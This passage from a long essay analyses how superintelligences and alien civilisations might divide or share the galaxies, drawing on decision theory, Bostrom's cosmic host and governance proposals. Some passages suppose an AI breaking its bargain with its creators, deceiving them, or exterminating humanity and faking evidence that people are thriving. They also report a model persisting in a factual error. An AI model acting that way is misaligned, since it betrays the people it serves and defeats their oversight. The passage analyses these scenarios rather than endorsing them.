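This limits how much space it makes sense to leave to others. Finnveden estimates that aliens would never reach about a third of the space that humanity could reach before them. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* gives a range of 30 to 95 per cent for the average share of the space that aliens would occupy in humanity's absence. In the formula given earlier for the gain from settling a galaxy, *e* is the chance that the galaxy would otherwise stay empty. If *e* is a third and alien use of a galaxy counts half as much as ours, settling it is still worth two thirds of what it would be worth with no rivals. The paper's range puts *e* between 5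 and 70 per cent, which changes the two thirds to between 53 and 85 per cent.

Even if alien values counted equally, Finnveden would still see value in settling the third of the space that nobody else would reach. That share would be smaller if another intelligent species evolved on Earth after human extinction. Finnveden puts the chance that none would at perhaps one in three, which leaves only about a tenth of the space permanently empty in expectation.

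Linked decisions also add to Riché's case for putting less effort into preventing human extinction. If people on Earth put slightly less effort into preventing extinction from causes other than AI, their choice is evidence that distant aliens do the same. Some of those aliens may then die out and leave space for neighbours whose values resemble ours. Finnveden thinks this effect is minor and would probably reduce the value of preventing such extinctions by less than half.

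Finnveden also concludes that it matters less who controls the galaxies. Suppose you support faction A in a struggle with faction B, but could instead work on reducing a danger that both fear. If you do, A will lose a little influence here. But on some distant planet a supporter of B is probably facing the same choice, and your decision is evidence that they will also stop fighting for influence, which would help A there. Both sides then gain from the reduced danger. The strength of this argument depends on how strong your choice is as evidence about what supporters of B will do, compared with what supporters of A will do. For people on Earth with different universe-wide values, Finnveden suggests that the evidence about B's supporters is at least 10 per cent as strong as the evidence about A's.

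The argument has few uses at present because, in Finnveden's view, the rivalries between AI companies and between the United States and China are not mainly contests between universe-wide values. It would apply better to a rivalry between several superintelligences that wanted different things from the same galaxies.

Some forms of help may not require giving up any space. Finnveden supposes that ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your idea of a good future, but that your decisions are linked only half as strongly to those of the larger group. Preventing suffering would then become five times as valuable relative to creating that good future. A civilisation that reasoned this way might keep its galaxies and make sure nobody suffered in them, which many other civilisations might prefer to receiving a few galaxies.

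Finnveden would leave most decisions about the distant future to later generations, who will have galaxies to allocate and will know much more about which values exist. For now, the main concern is to avoid irreversible mistakes. One unusual danger is learning too much too soon, because agents who follow evidential decision theory can influence only what they have not yet learned.

### How much territory a weak link would justify

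The early-and-late example shows what these weights would mean for territory. Suppose that early and late civilisations are equally likely to hold any given set of values. An early one keeps a share *s* of its region and leaves the rest to its late neighbour. Let ω be the strength of the link between its decision and those of early civilisations with different values, compared with those that share its values. With square-root returns, it should choose *s* to maximise

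√*s* + ω√(1 − *s*).

The first term is what civilisations with its values keep when they are early, and the second is what they receive when they are late. The best share to leave to the neighbour is then

1 − *s* = ω²/(1 + ω²).

| Relative strength of the link, ω | Best share to leave to the late civilisation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 20% |
| 1/3 | 10% |
| 1/10 | 1% |

If the link is a half, Finnveden's upper limit, an early civilisation should double its neighbour's share from 10 to 20 per cent. If the link is a third, it should leave the neighbour the 10 per cent that the neighbour would have got anyway. A link of a tenth matters only if the neighbour would otherwise get almost nothing, for instance because the early civilisation's frontier reached the neighbour's home before the neighbour could launch probes. In that case, 1 per cent of the region would be worth 0.1 to the neighbour,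 and giving it up would reduce the early civilisation's value by only 0.005.

So even if the theory is right, weak links justify only small reserves for civilisations that would otherwise be shut out. Equal division requires links almost as strong between agents with different values as between agents with the same values. If returns do not diminish, the best policy is to leave nothing unless ω is at least 1.

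### Why a powerful agent might still keep everything

An agent that follows functional decision theory cooperates with a near-copy because it expects to get more of what it wants that way, not because it is generous. It defects against an agent that would cooperate regardless. If it wants paperclips, it will give up a galaxy only if it expects more paperclips somewhere as a result.

A superintelligence with no concern for people may have no reason to give them a share of the universe, even if they built or released it in exchange for one. It gains from honoring that bargain only if their decision to release it depended on whether it would really do so. If they would have released it anyway, because a competitor was close behind or because they could not tell an honest system from a deceptive one, it gets more by keeping everything. Similarly, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the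 closed box regardless of what you will do, even someone who normally takes only that box should take both.

People who could predict a system's behavior millions of years ahead might be able to make such a bargain. But if they understood it that well, they could probably have built one that shared their values and needed nothing in return.

Finnveden suggests that an AI might treat people well in exchange for benefits from distant agents, if those agents cared specifically about preserving young civilisations and the AI's decisions were linked to theirs. The agents would have to want this more than anything else they could get with the same resources. A sceptic can reply that they could create flourishing civilisations more easily in their own territory than by giving a paperclip maximiser something in return for tolerating one.

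Defenders of the idea answer that the share given up could be tiny. Some suggest between a millionth and a trillionth of the available resources. A trillionth of 20 billion galaxies is a fiftieth of one galaxy, which is still billions of stars if that galaxy is the size of the Milky Way. An agent might give up so little because of a very slight preference for sharing, or a small chance of getting something in return. The sceptic's argument is therefore much stronger against large shares than against small ones, though an agent that counts every star equally still needs some reason to give up even a small share.

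Two mature civilisations are in a better position to bargain than people facing a superintelligence, because each has territory the other might want and may understand the other well enough to judge whether it would keep a deal. A civilisation that is still young when the frontier reaches it has neither advantage.

Agents that share may also be uncommon among those with a lot of space. In the early-and-late example, a civilisation that would keep everything if early gets 70 per cent of the region on average when paired with one that would share. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes more generally that a decision theory can maximise expected utility without helping its followers acquire more resources. A superintelligence should therefore expect sharers to hold less space on average than other agents, which gives it less to gain from cooperating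 with them.

### Agreeing on the same split

Equal shares seemed natural in the example because the two civilisations were exactly alike. Real civilisations could measure shares by galaxies, matter or inhabitants, or they could try to equalise how much each side gains by its own standards. Without contact, they would all have to arrive at the same rule independently.

Even well-known rules for fair bargaining give different answers. Suppose that A's value is proportional to its share of the territory, *x*, that B's is the square root of its own share, 1 − *x*, and that both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, *x*√(1 − *x*), and gives A two thirds of the territory. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, so here *x* = √(1 − *x*), and A gets about 62 per cent and B about 38.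 If A insists on its Nash share and B on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their claims overlap on about 5 per cent of the territory.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warns that agents may commit too early, with disastrous results. In one example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash share as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky share. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

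The motive for committing early is clearest in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. If both do it at once, they crash. Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions are prone to races to commit first, because they threaten others who are likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. They would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit before the others do.

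The outcome of this kind of race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other's commitments, which may differ from the order in which they made them. Two civilisations that never exchange a signal could take part if each can reason about the other. A thousand years of extra research barely moves the border between distant civilisations, but a little extra thought could weaken a civilisation's bargaining position by revealing that the other side had already made a demand. Kokotajlo adds that adopting an updateless policy amounts to making many commitments at once. The policy that might lead a civilisation to share could therefore also commit it to a demand that others will not accept.

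*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that superintelligences would not necessarily escape this trap, because more intelligence does not obviously help if the agents started with different ideas of fairness and each is afraid to reconsider. According to the essay, Yudkowsky is more optimistic and expects superintelligences to coordinate on an outcome in which no agent could do better without another doing worse.

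*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that a war can be wasteful in hindsight even if both sides followed the strategy that looked best beforehand. The essay still says smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only to arguments that present this as certain.

Linked decisions might discourage agents from racing to commit first. Finnveden points out that committing early may improve one agent's position while putting everyone at risk. If an agent's restraint is evidence that others will hold back too, it has a reason to wait. Agents could also agree to a delay before commitments become binding, so that each can withdraw after seeing what the others have done, but they would need some way to observe one another.

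A civilisation could also allow for honest disagreement about what is fair. In the bargaining example, B could avoid war by accepting a third of the territory instead of 38 per cent, which would reduce the value of its share by less than 7 per cent. But a civilisation known to accept less than it considers fair gives others a reason to demand more.

### Looking for a norm instead of a bargain

Civilisations might avoid some of these problems by looking for a norm that almost everyone could accept, instead of bargaining separately with each partner. They could reason about what agents in general would agree to, much as moral philosophers try to do, without having to simulate one another in detail.

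Such reasoning need not go round in circles. Let *x* be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose everyone follows the norm if they can prove that its being provable would be enough to make it true. In symbols, this is

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.

Payor's lemma shows that *x* then follows. If *x* is provable, so is the weaker statement □*x* → *x*, and by the assumption everyone then follows the norm. That argument is itself a proof of □*x* → *x*, so the condition in the assumption holds and everyone does follow the norm. Like the earlier result about programs that read each other's code, this shows that agents can cooperate without an endless chain of predictions. The argument assumes that they have already settled on the same norm and adopted this way of following it.

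Respect for boundaries is one norm that might be widely shared. Cells, households and countries all depend on boundaries, and people generally think others should ask before crossing one. In space, the norm would require civilisations to get consent before entering a place where someone else lives.

This norm would give a late civilisation much less than an equal split. A young species inside another's territory might keep its home system, but the norm does not determine who should get the empty galaxies, and it would protect whoever settled them first. An early civilisation would give up very little by leaving one star system to each young species. This fits the earlier result that weak links can justify small reserves even when they cannot justify dividing a region equally.

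The case for boundaries as a universal norm relies mainly on examples from Earth, where people often violate boundaries. Even those who find the case plausible do not expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically. A superintelligence could understand the norm and still ask what it would gain by following it.

### Caring about aliens for their own sake

A civilisation may want to leave space to aliens because it cares about them. This reason does not depend on a particular decision theory, on the universe being enormous, or on any expectation that the aliens would do the same.

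Linked decisions and moral concern can favour different aliens. Linked decisions could give a civilisation reason to help another that reasoned in a similar way, even if it found the other's values repellent, like those of the sadists in Oesterheld's donation game. Moral concern would not give it reason to help them, but could give it reason to protect a species too young or too simple to have a theory of rational choice, and whose behaviour was no evidence about anyone else's.

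How much space moral concern would justify giving up depends on what the aliens are like. If they have experiences, care for one another and build something worth having, a galaxy they settle may be far better than an empty one. Meeting minds unlike their own might also make people's future richer, even if they had fewer galaxies. But nobody knows whether most intelligent aliens would be conscious, and some might be cruel. Someone who cares about all conscious beings might want to keep territory away from a cruel species to protect another.

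A civilisation could also care about aliens and keep most of the space. Suppose humanity's descendants could reach three times as many galaxies as their neighbours. They would have to give away a third of their territory to make the shares equal. They might value fairness but still think their own civilisation would do so much more good with those galaxies that the gift would be a mistake. They would have a stronger moral reason to help if their neighbours had no room to live.

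Whether a superintelligence cares about the welfare of aliens depends on its goals. An AI that cares only about paperclips might leave aliens some territory because it expected to gain by doing so, or because taking the territory would use too many resources, but not for their sake. If an AI's goals included the welfare of others, the aliens would not need to offer it anything in return for territory.

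## Norms set by older or stronger civilisations

A superintelligence that cared nothing for aliens might still hesitate to take every galaxy it could reach if older or more powerful beings objected. In his draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that such beings probably exist, and that a new superintelligence would have reason to respect their norms even before meeting them. He calls them the cosmic host, the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale.

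### Why there might be a host

The host need not be nearby. Bostrom considers alien civilisations within the observable universe possible but arguably unlikely, and relies mostly on other possibilities. Many advanced civilisations could exist if space is infinite or there are other universes, and evidential cooperation relies on the same possibilities. A god would also count as a host, as would a sufficiently powerful superintelligence that people build in the future.

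The host could also be whoever runs a computer simulation in which we live. A mature civilisation could simulate histories like ours so many times that simulated people would greatly outnumber the originals. Unless such simulations are rare, we are probably in one. Bostrom adds that whether we are may depend on quantum physics. Suppose a quantum event has an even chance of producing a civilisation that runs vast numbers of simulations. If only one outcome happens, people who reject the self-indication assumption should put the chance that they live in a simulation at about 50 per cent. If both outcomes happen in different branches, as in the many-worlds interpretation, nearly everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

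Among these hosts, a simulator could intervene anywhere in our world, while a civilisation far outside the reachable universe could never send anything here. Even a host with complete control might choose not to intervene. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee this, but might refuse out of respect for the child's freedom to choose.

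### How a host could influence what it cannot reach

A host might care about distant places because it cares about whoever lives there. It might also have a strategic reason. If one member bases its behaviour on how it expects newcomers to act, other members have a stake in what newcomers do.

Bostrom suggests that the host could influence a newcomer by changing something in the host's own territory that the newcomer cares about. Suppose a superintelligence wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are. A distant host could make some if it predicted that the superintelligence would leave young species alone. This is a form of acausal trade, so it works only if each side can predict the other well enough. A newcomer could also come within the host's direct reach later, for instance by meeting one of the host's members in space.

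Any superintelligence with something to gain or lose could have prudential reasons to follow these norms. Bostrom also gives moral reasons, which would influence only a superintelligence with moral motives. A passenger strong enough to close the window in a shared sleeping compartment may still have a moral reason to leave it open if everyone else wants it open. Older and wiser minds may know more about morality than one species with a troubled history. On some views, morality may partly consist of norms like theirs.

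### What the norms would mean for empty space

Bostrom hopes that a superintelligence from Earth would become a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates, respects the host's preferences and doesn't push its own too hard. Under the norms, it might be free to use some of its resources as it liked. In earlier work, Bostrom guessed that the norms would also require newcomers to avoid harming anything the host probably values, to promote cooperation and to be modest. He also guessed that newcomers should secure resources and later make them subject to the norms.

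If that last guess is right, a superintelligence should settle empty galaxies and look after them as a trustee. If it settled all 20 billion reachable galaxies and kept 1 per cent for its own purposes, it would still have 200 million, more than the largest territories in the simulations by Hanson and colleagues.

This conclusion is convenient for anyone who wants to expand, since any expansionist could claim to be a trustee. A real trustee would have to avoid using up most of the matter before it learned the rules. It could also delay launching while it tried to work them out, and would lose little by waiting if it had no rivals.

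The norms might also reward civilisations for taking more space. Bostrom lists several ways to divide influence over the norms, including one vote for each civilisation, each person or each joule of available energy. Votes by energy would favour whoever took the most stars, but one vote for each civilisation would not. Earlier or more powerful civilisations might also get extra votes. Bostrom thinks a newcomer should not insist on whichever scheme it finds fairest.

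A host might find some newcomers easier to accommodate than others. Bostrom observes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A superintelligence that valued each additional galaxy as much as the last would be more likely to clash with the host, unless the host's members shared its goal.

### Whether shared norms could form

Bostrom gives several reasons why the host's members might agree, though he allows that they might be fighting one another. Advanced societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves might converge on the same values. AI systems that don't share their makers' values might all diverge from them in similar ways. Even members at war might all want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

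*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique, questions whether aliens would be rational in the way Bostrom's argument requires, whether they would want to expand, and whether they would think enough like a superintelligence from Earth to reach the same conclusions. It also distinguishes norms that form through contact from those that form through bargaining over influence or coordination without contact.

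Neighbouring civilisations in contact would probably develop the most familiar kind of norm, but they could check only what happened near their border. They might agree not to cross it, though they could hardly enforce a rule about how each treats young species a hundred million light-years inside its own territory.

A strong civilisation might also influence weaker ones without occupying them, as powerful countries often do on Earth. But a rule it can impose with little effort is closer to domination than to a shared norm. The weaker civilisations have a prudential reason to obey, but not necessarily a moral one. Such influence also depends on large differences in power, which should be uncommon if civilisations reach the same technological ceiling and can defend their galaxies easily.

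Coordination without contact requires civilisations to reason alike, and life on Earth gives little reason to expect that they would. Octopuses are intelligent and have dexterous arms, but have never built a telescope. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution does not generally tend towards human-like thinking or technology. The case for shared goals is also disputed. Gallow (2024) modelled agents with randomly chosen preferences and found that they tended towards common means less strongly than the usual argument for instrumental convergence suggests.

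A superintelligence would meet at its borders only civilisations able to build reliable machines and plan over millions of years, so they probably share some practical reasoning and an interest in resources. This makes bargaining over a border easier to imagine than agreement about morality. Bostrom replies that the failure of human societies to converge on shared norms so far is weak evidence against future convergence, because technology may profoundly change their circumstances. His argument leaves convergence possible but does not show that it is likely.

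Many advanced civilisations may not want to influence anyone. Some might blend into their surroundings, or guard their territory while they wait billions of years for a colder universe where computing takes less energy. Others might avoid contact because they value the differences between civilisations. If most mature civilisations are like this, the host's norms represent only the minority that want influence.

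Humanity could also have arisen before any host existed in this region. Humanity's superintelligence might then help set the norms that later civilisations inherit.

### Tests on language models

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than people at working out what the norms are. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a follow-up to the 2026 critique, describes an attempt to find out whether instructions can make existing language models favour a cosmic host, which is a much simpler question.

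Language models wrote the 30 moral dilemmas used in the tests, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. Each model tested chose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. It answered the dilemmas both with no special instructions and after reading a constitution, a document describing how a superintelligence should behave.

The constitutions began as 37 clauses modelled on principles that the AI company Anthropic had published. Six simulated delegates proposed amendments, and a language model combined the amendments into versions that assigned a 10 or 90 per cent probability to the host's existence. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five delegates represented Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist, virtue-based and Kyoto School ethics, and the sixth represented the host.

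Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms in 18 per cent of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus models in 3 to 7 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 in 0 to 11 per cent. The 90 per cent constitution raised Gemini's figure to 35 per cent, and the 10 per cent one lowered it by 15 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6's figure changed by only 3 points, or one dilemma in 30, and GPT-5.1 moved away from the host's norms.

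Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare but kept the idea of choosing policies for many similar agents. It raised Gemini's figure by 25 points, more than the 90 per cent constitution had. This suggests that Gemini was responding to the decision theory and not only to mentions of aliens. But the shorter constitution also lacked a rule that put preventing severe suffering first. That rule had led several models to reject the host's answer in one dilemma, so removing it may explain part of the difference.

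The models also discussed the host with one another. A copy of Claude Opus 4.1 that was supposed to be sympathetic to the idea had largely stopped defending it by the 24th turn. In another discussion, Gemini insisted that a constitution gave about 90 per cent confidence in the host, although the text gave 10 per cent. The other models quoted the correct passage, but in one of the two runs Gemini never admitted its mistake.

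These tests show how a few models from early 2026 responded to particular prompts. Most used only three runs, and language models wrote both the dilemmas and most of the constitutions. None of the models had to discover a norm or give up anything to follow one, and nobody knows which answers a real host would prefer. The results are therefore almost no evidence of what a superintelligence would do with billions of galaxies at stake.

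### Restraint in case someone is watching

A superintelligence might behave cautiously even if no older or stronger civilisation exists, because it cannot rule one out. One version of this argument is that destroying humanity, its creators, would be irreversible and might lead a civilisation it met later to see it as too dangerous to deal with. Sparing humanity would avoid that risk and require it to give up little.

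Let *p* be the probability that restraint prevents a penalty, *q* the probability that restraint brings on a penalty of the same size, and *L* the share of the superintelligence's resources that either penalty would take. If restraint uses up a share *c*, and value is proportional to resources, then restraint is worthwhile if

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*.

The table shows how large the difference between *p* and *q* must be. The figures for delay use Ord's estimate of how fast the reachable universe shrinks.

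| Form of restraint | Difference needed if the penalty takes everything | Difference needed if the penalty takes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the Solar System to humanity, with no delay | less than 1 in 10¹⁸ | less than 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| Launch a year later to spare humanity | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 500 million |
| Spend a million years studying possible norms | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Leave 1 per cent of the galaxies empty | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
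| Leave half of the galaxies empty | 1 in 2 | impossible |

A year's delay would lose far more than the Solar System is worth. But sparing humanity might cause little delay, since Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plan takes apart only Mercury. If the difference between *p* and *q* were one in ten million and the penalty were the loss of everything, a delay of up to 500 years would be worthwhile, but leaving 1 per cent of the galaxies empty would not.

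A small *p* alone is therefore no reason for restraint, because *q* may be just as large. A host might want newcomers to gather resources quickly, or prefer partners that had shown their strength. Simulators might be looking for the most ruthless agents. If these possibilities are as likely as their opposites, they cancel out, however large the penalties are. People might also build a second superintelligence to challenge the first, and the first could consider that danger much more likely than any alien punishment.

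The best reason to think *p* is larger than *q* is that restraint keeps options open. A superintelligence that spares humanity can change its mind later. The same reasoning favours settling empty galaxies, because a galaxy left alone may be permanently lost to a rival or to cosmic expansion. Settling it but leaving most of its matter untouched would keep more options open than staying away. Uncertainty about a host is therefore a much clearer reason to spare inhabited planets than to leave empty space alone.

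Sparing humanity may also be weak evidence of good character because it takes so few resources. A ruthless superintelligence would do it too if it expected a reward, or it might kill everyone and fake the evidence that they were thriving. Two superintelligences might instead inspect each other's designs, but each would then expose its weaknesses to a stranger that might be more advanced. Bostrom adds that the host may judge how a newcomer reached its decision, and that a purely maximising attitude might be wrong. A superintelligence that spared people only because of the formula above might fail that test.

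It is also unclear who could impose a large penalty. If defending a galaxy takes far fewer resources than attacking it, a neighbour with similar technology could refuse to trade but would struggle to take much territory. Only a much stronger civilisation, or one already in place, could take everything.

### What the empty sky says about enforcement

A host in Andromeda could not stop a launch from Earth in time, just as an attacker there would react too late to a young civilisation. By the time any response reached Earth, probes travelling at 99 per cent of light speed would be nearly five million light-years away. To prevent expansion, a host would need machines in or near the Solar System before the first launch.

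Nobody has seen any sign of such machines or of settled galaxies nearby. The simplest explanation is that no host is close enough to enforce anything. The main alternative is a hidden power, like the quiet expansionists described earlier. Such a power would have tolerated life on Earth so far, but that is little evidence of whether it would tolerate probes leaving for other galaxies.

The empty sky suggests that any old power in this region does not encourage visible expansion, since we would probably see the results if it did. An empty sky is also what we would expect if such a power discouraged expansion.

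Suppose we start with a 98 per cent chance that there is no host nearby, a 1 per cent chance of one that punishes expansion and a 1 per cent chance of one that punishes restraint. Suppose also that the sky would have only a one in ten chance of being as empty as it is if the host punished restraint, but would certainly be this empty otherwise. Given the empty sky, a host that punishes expansion remains about 1 per cent likely, while one that punishes restraint falls to 0.1 per cent. The difference between *p* and *q* is then 0.9 percentage points. If the penalty were the loss of everything, this difference would justify a million years of study, but would fall just short of justifying leaving 1 per cent of the galaxies empty.

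The starting probabilities in this example are invented. If each kind of host had a starting probability of one in a billion, the same reasoning would justify a delay of only about four and a half years. A superintelligence could also improve on such guesses by searching the Solar System and nearby stars before launching. A thousand-year search would put only about one in five million of the galaxies out of reach.

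None of this helps with a simulator, who could make the sky look empty whatever was true outside the simulation. Modelling billions of settled galaxies in detail might take so much computing power that the simulator would end the simulation, or the simulator might be running it to see how civilisations expand. There is no obvious reason to think one more likely than the other.

The empty sky is also weak evidence against distant civilisations that expand at close to the speed of light, since we would see them only shortly before they arrived. But they could not govern Earth's first launches if they typically arrived hundreds of millions of years later, as in the simulations by Hanson and colleagues.

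## How space could be governed jointly

Factions from Earth all start from the same place, so before any probe leaves they can agree on rules for space and build the means to enforce them. Civilisations that meet at a border can negotiate, but by then each has sent probes across an enormous region. Civilisations that never meet can only set limits on themselves.

### Dividing the galaxies before launch

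The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating outer space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, the usual interpretation used to be that this also ruled out private ownership, because private property normally depends on a state to guarantee it. Space companies and their supporters now dispute that interpretation. Either way, the treaty has no procedure for allocating galaxies.

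A supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) sketches one way to govern space jointly. *AI 2040* describes a scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the supplement, a treaty turns the reachable universe into property. Everyone receives a claim, which they can keep or trade, and rules against slavery and torture apply wherever people settle. With 10 billion people and 20 billion galaxies, an equal claim would be two galaxies.

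The paper argues for an early agreement because people who expect the strongest bargainers to get the most will compete for position as superintelligence approaches, instead of cooperating to make it safer. It also discusses distributing a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a thousand years. So few galaxies pass out of reach in a thousand years that later generations could have a say with almost no loss of resources.

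Each faction would give up the chance to take more than its share. Someone would have to watch every launcher to catch a breach in time, because nobody can stop a fast probe once it has left for another owner's galaxy.

Critics object that if claims can be traded freely, people with money on Earth could buy galaxies from people without it, and today's inequality might then last for billions of years. Russia did something similar in the 1990s, when it gave citizens shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of what the state had given away.

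*If the stars were given out today* considers dividing the galaxies in proportion to present wealth. With ten billion people, someone who owned a millionth of the world's wealth would get 20,000 galaxies, and someone with a hundredth of the average would get a fiftieth of a galaxy. That is still about two billion stars, so the poorest would be rich by any present standard. Critics answer that people may tire of luxuries without tiring of life, and that a thousand galaxies could support a life about a thousand times as long as one galaxy could.

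One remedy is to forbid people to sell or mortgage their claims, as many countries forbid them to sell their organs, but this would block trades that both sides wanted. Another remedy is to allot only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of the same thickness to a later process. There would be more than 16 million shells, and half of the reachable volume lies more than 13 billion light-years away, so nearly all of it would remain unallotted. But probes bound for the farthest galaxies would have to leave before anyone knew who owned their destination, and receive that information by radio on the way. If later rounds gave every person an equal share, people could copy themselves to get more.

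The rich might be able to buy less than the critics fear, because if owners valued their galaxies even moderately, all the money on Earth might persuade only a minority to sell. A more basic problem is that property might not survive superintelligence. Ownership depends on someone strong enough to enforce it, and a superintelligence with its own goals might ignore property rights. If superintelligent systems did enforce ownership, a dictator could hold a share of the universe as securely as anyone else. The rule against torture would prevent some of the worst abuses. A right to leave might help with the rest, though the nearest refuge could be millions of light-years away.

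### Dangers that spread between galaxies

Owners who respected one another's property could still put everyone in danger. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone looks for events that could destroy a civilisation of any size. One candidate is vacuum decay. Empty space may be only temporarily stable, and a sufficiently violent experiment might tip a small region into a more stable state. That region would grow at the speed of light and destroy all the matter it reached, so nobody in its path would have any warning.

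Strange matter, a hypothetical dense form of matter, might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact, but an advanced civilisation might be able to push it away. The table gives some of Stone's guesses.

| Danger | Chance that it could happen | Chance that it would then end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Hostile self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
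| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

Stone originally thought it extremely likely that at least one danger of this kind was real. In a follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone puts the probability at 20 to 70 per cent. Stone also assumed in the first essay that attackers have the advantage in space, but leans towards defenders in the second. An advantage for defenders would reduce the threat from self-replicating weapons but not from vacuum decay.

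Stone's main argument concerns numbers. If each of *N* settled star systems has a small chance *p* of causing such a disaster in any century, the chance that at least one does so within *t* centuries is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*) ≈ 1 − exp(−*pNt*).

If each of 100 billion systems has a chance *p* of one in a trillion per century of starting a disaster that can spread everywhere, the total risk is about 10 per cent per century and passes 50 per cent within 700 years. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent for a billion years, *p* would have to be less than one in 10²⁰. Settling more systems protects a civilisation against local accidents such as asteroid impacts, but increases its exposure to disasters that can spread everywhere.

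The calculation assumes that *p* is above zero, but physics may forbid all such disasters. It also treats the systems as independent. Stone points out that if the same AI ran every system, they would probably all cause the disaster or all avoid it. Advanced civilisations might also agree not to destroy the universe, even if they agreed on little else. Cosmic expansion limits the damage, because even a disaster spreading at light speed can never get beyond what is now the reachable universe.

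In Stone's account, disaster becomes inevitable only when the actors in space are powerful, numerous and free to diverge, so a plan to prevent it has to remove at least one of these conditions. Civilisations could give up further growth and accept a cap on resources, set below what the most dangerous experiment requires. An enforcer much larger than any of them would monitor them and disarm any that exceeded the cap. However, several civilisations could pool their resources to get around the cap, and the enforcer might become corrupt or cause the disaster itself.

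A cap would also be hard to enforce from outside. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, the enforcer would need a force much stronger than each civilisation's defences. It would have to keep such a force near every civilisation, since help from another galaxy would arrive millions of years late. Stone considers letting neighbours enforce the cap together, but billions of civilisations would then have to keep agreeing that it was worthwhile.

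Limited expansion would avoid much of this. Machines could collect energy from other stars while every independent decision-maker stayed at home, or people could live in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. Both arrangements would mean giving up independence but not resources. The risk is that an outpost could begin to act for itself, and the home system might not find out until it was too late.

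If independent settlers leave, Stone thinks their government must travel with them or ahead of them. It must also be impossible to overthrow, and it must recognise and observe every route to disaster and have the power to block each one. Stone remarks that this comes close to describing God, and doubts that anything less than a superintelligence could meet these requirements.

### A guardian on every probe

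The AI 2040 supplement mentions in passing that each probe could carry a superintelligent guardian. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens.

Forethought first argues that ordinary policing would fail between galaxies. Suppose settlers seize a galaxy that belongs to someone else. Neighbours 10 million light-years away learn of it 10 million years later, and a fleet travelling at 99 per cent of light speed needs another 10.1 million years to arrive. By then the settlers have had 20 million years to prepare. Each neighbour would also rather let another send the fleet. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months. A message from Andromeda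 takes ten million times as long.

Threatening to stop cooperating works little better. In Forethought's example, someone on Earth devotes some resources to computers that produce as much happiness as possible, because a partner in Andromeda wants this. In return, the partner agrees to run copies of that person. The person might not be able to tell through a telescope what the partner's computers were doing. Even if they could, the partner would have benefited for more than two million years before the person could respond.

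Distant partners can also respond to each other only a limited number of times before cosmic expansion ends their contact. Neither side could punish cheating in the last exchange. If both therefore expect to be cheated in that exchange, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange.

A local guardian could prevent the offence instead. The plan has five steps:

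1. Before any fast probe leaves, people settle the guardian's design and rules. They might wait until technology is nearly mature, when they should know which disasters physics allows.
2. Every probe that could start a race for territory, or build something capable of destroying a galaxy, carries a guardian.
3. On arrival, the guardian keeps a decisive advantage over everyone else in the star system. It watches the growth of heavy industry and checks that any new superintelligence shares its rules or cannot interfere.
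4. It allows no probe to leave without a copy of itself, and stops launches that break the rules against wasteful racing.
5. It prevents settlers from seizing others' property, endangering the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise, they govern themselves.

Settlers would give up the power to do these things, along with much of their privacy. Light crosses a planetary system in hours, so the guardian could notice preparations almost at once and stop them before they succeeded.

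Forethought would let probes leave without a guardian if they are very slow or cannot copy themselves. A faster guardian sent later could soon overtake a slow probe, but a probe travelling close to light speed might have established a well-defended colony by the time the guardian arrived. Nobody yet knows how capable a probe would have to be to pose a threat.

The same guardians could enforce contracts. In the example, the guardian in Andromeda would inspect the partner's computers and make sure they ran the promised copies, while the one in the Solar System would make sure the person on Earth kept their side of the bargain. Neither guardian would need news from the other, so the contract, once agreed, could be enforced even after cosmic expansion had cut the two sides off from each other. Forethought also suggests, less firmly, that the guardians could collect taxes for public goods such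 as research and defence against aliens.

### Changing the rules and ending them

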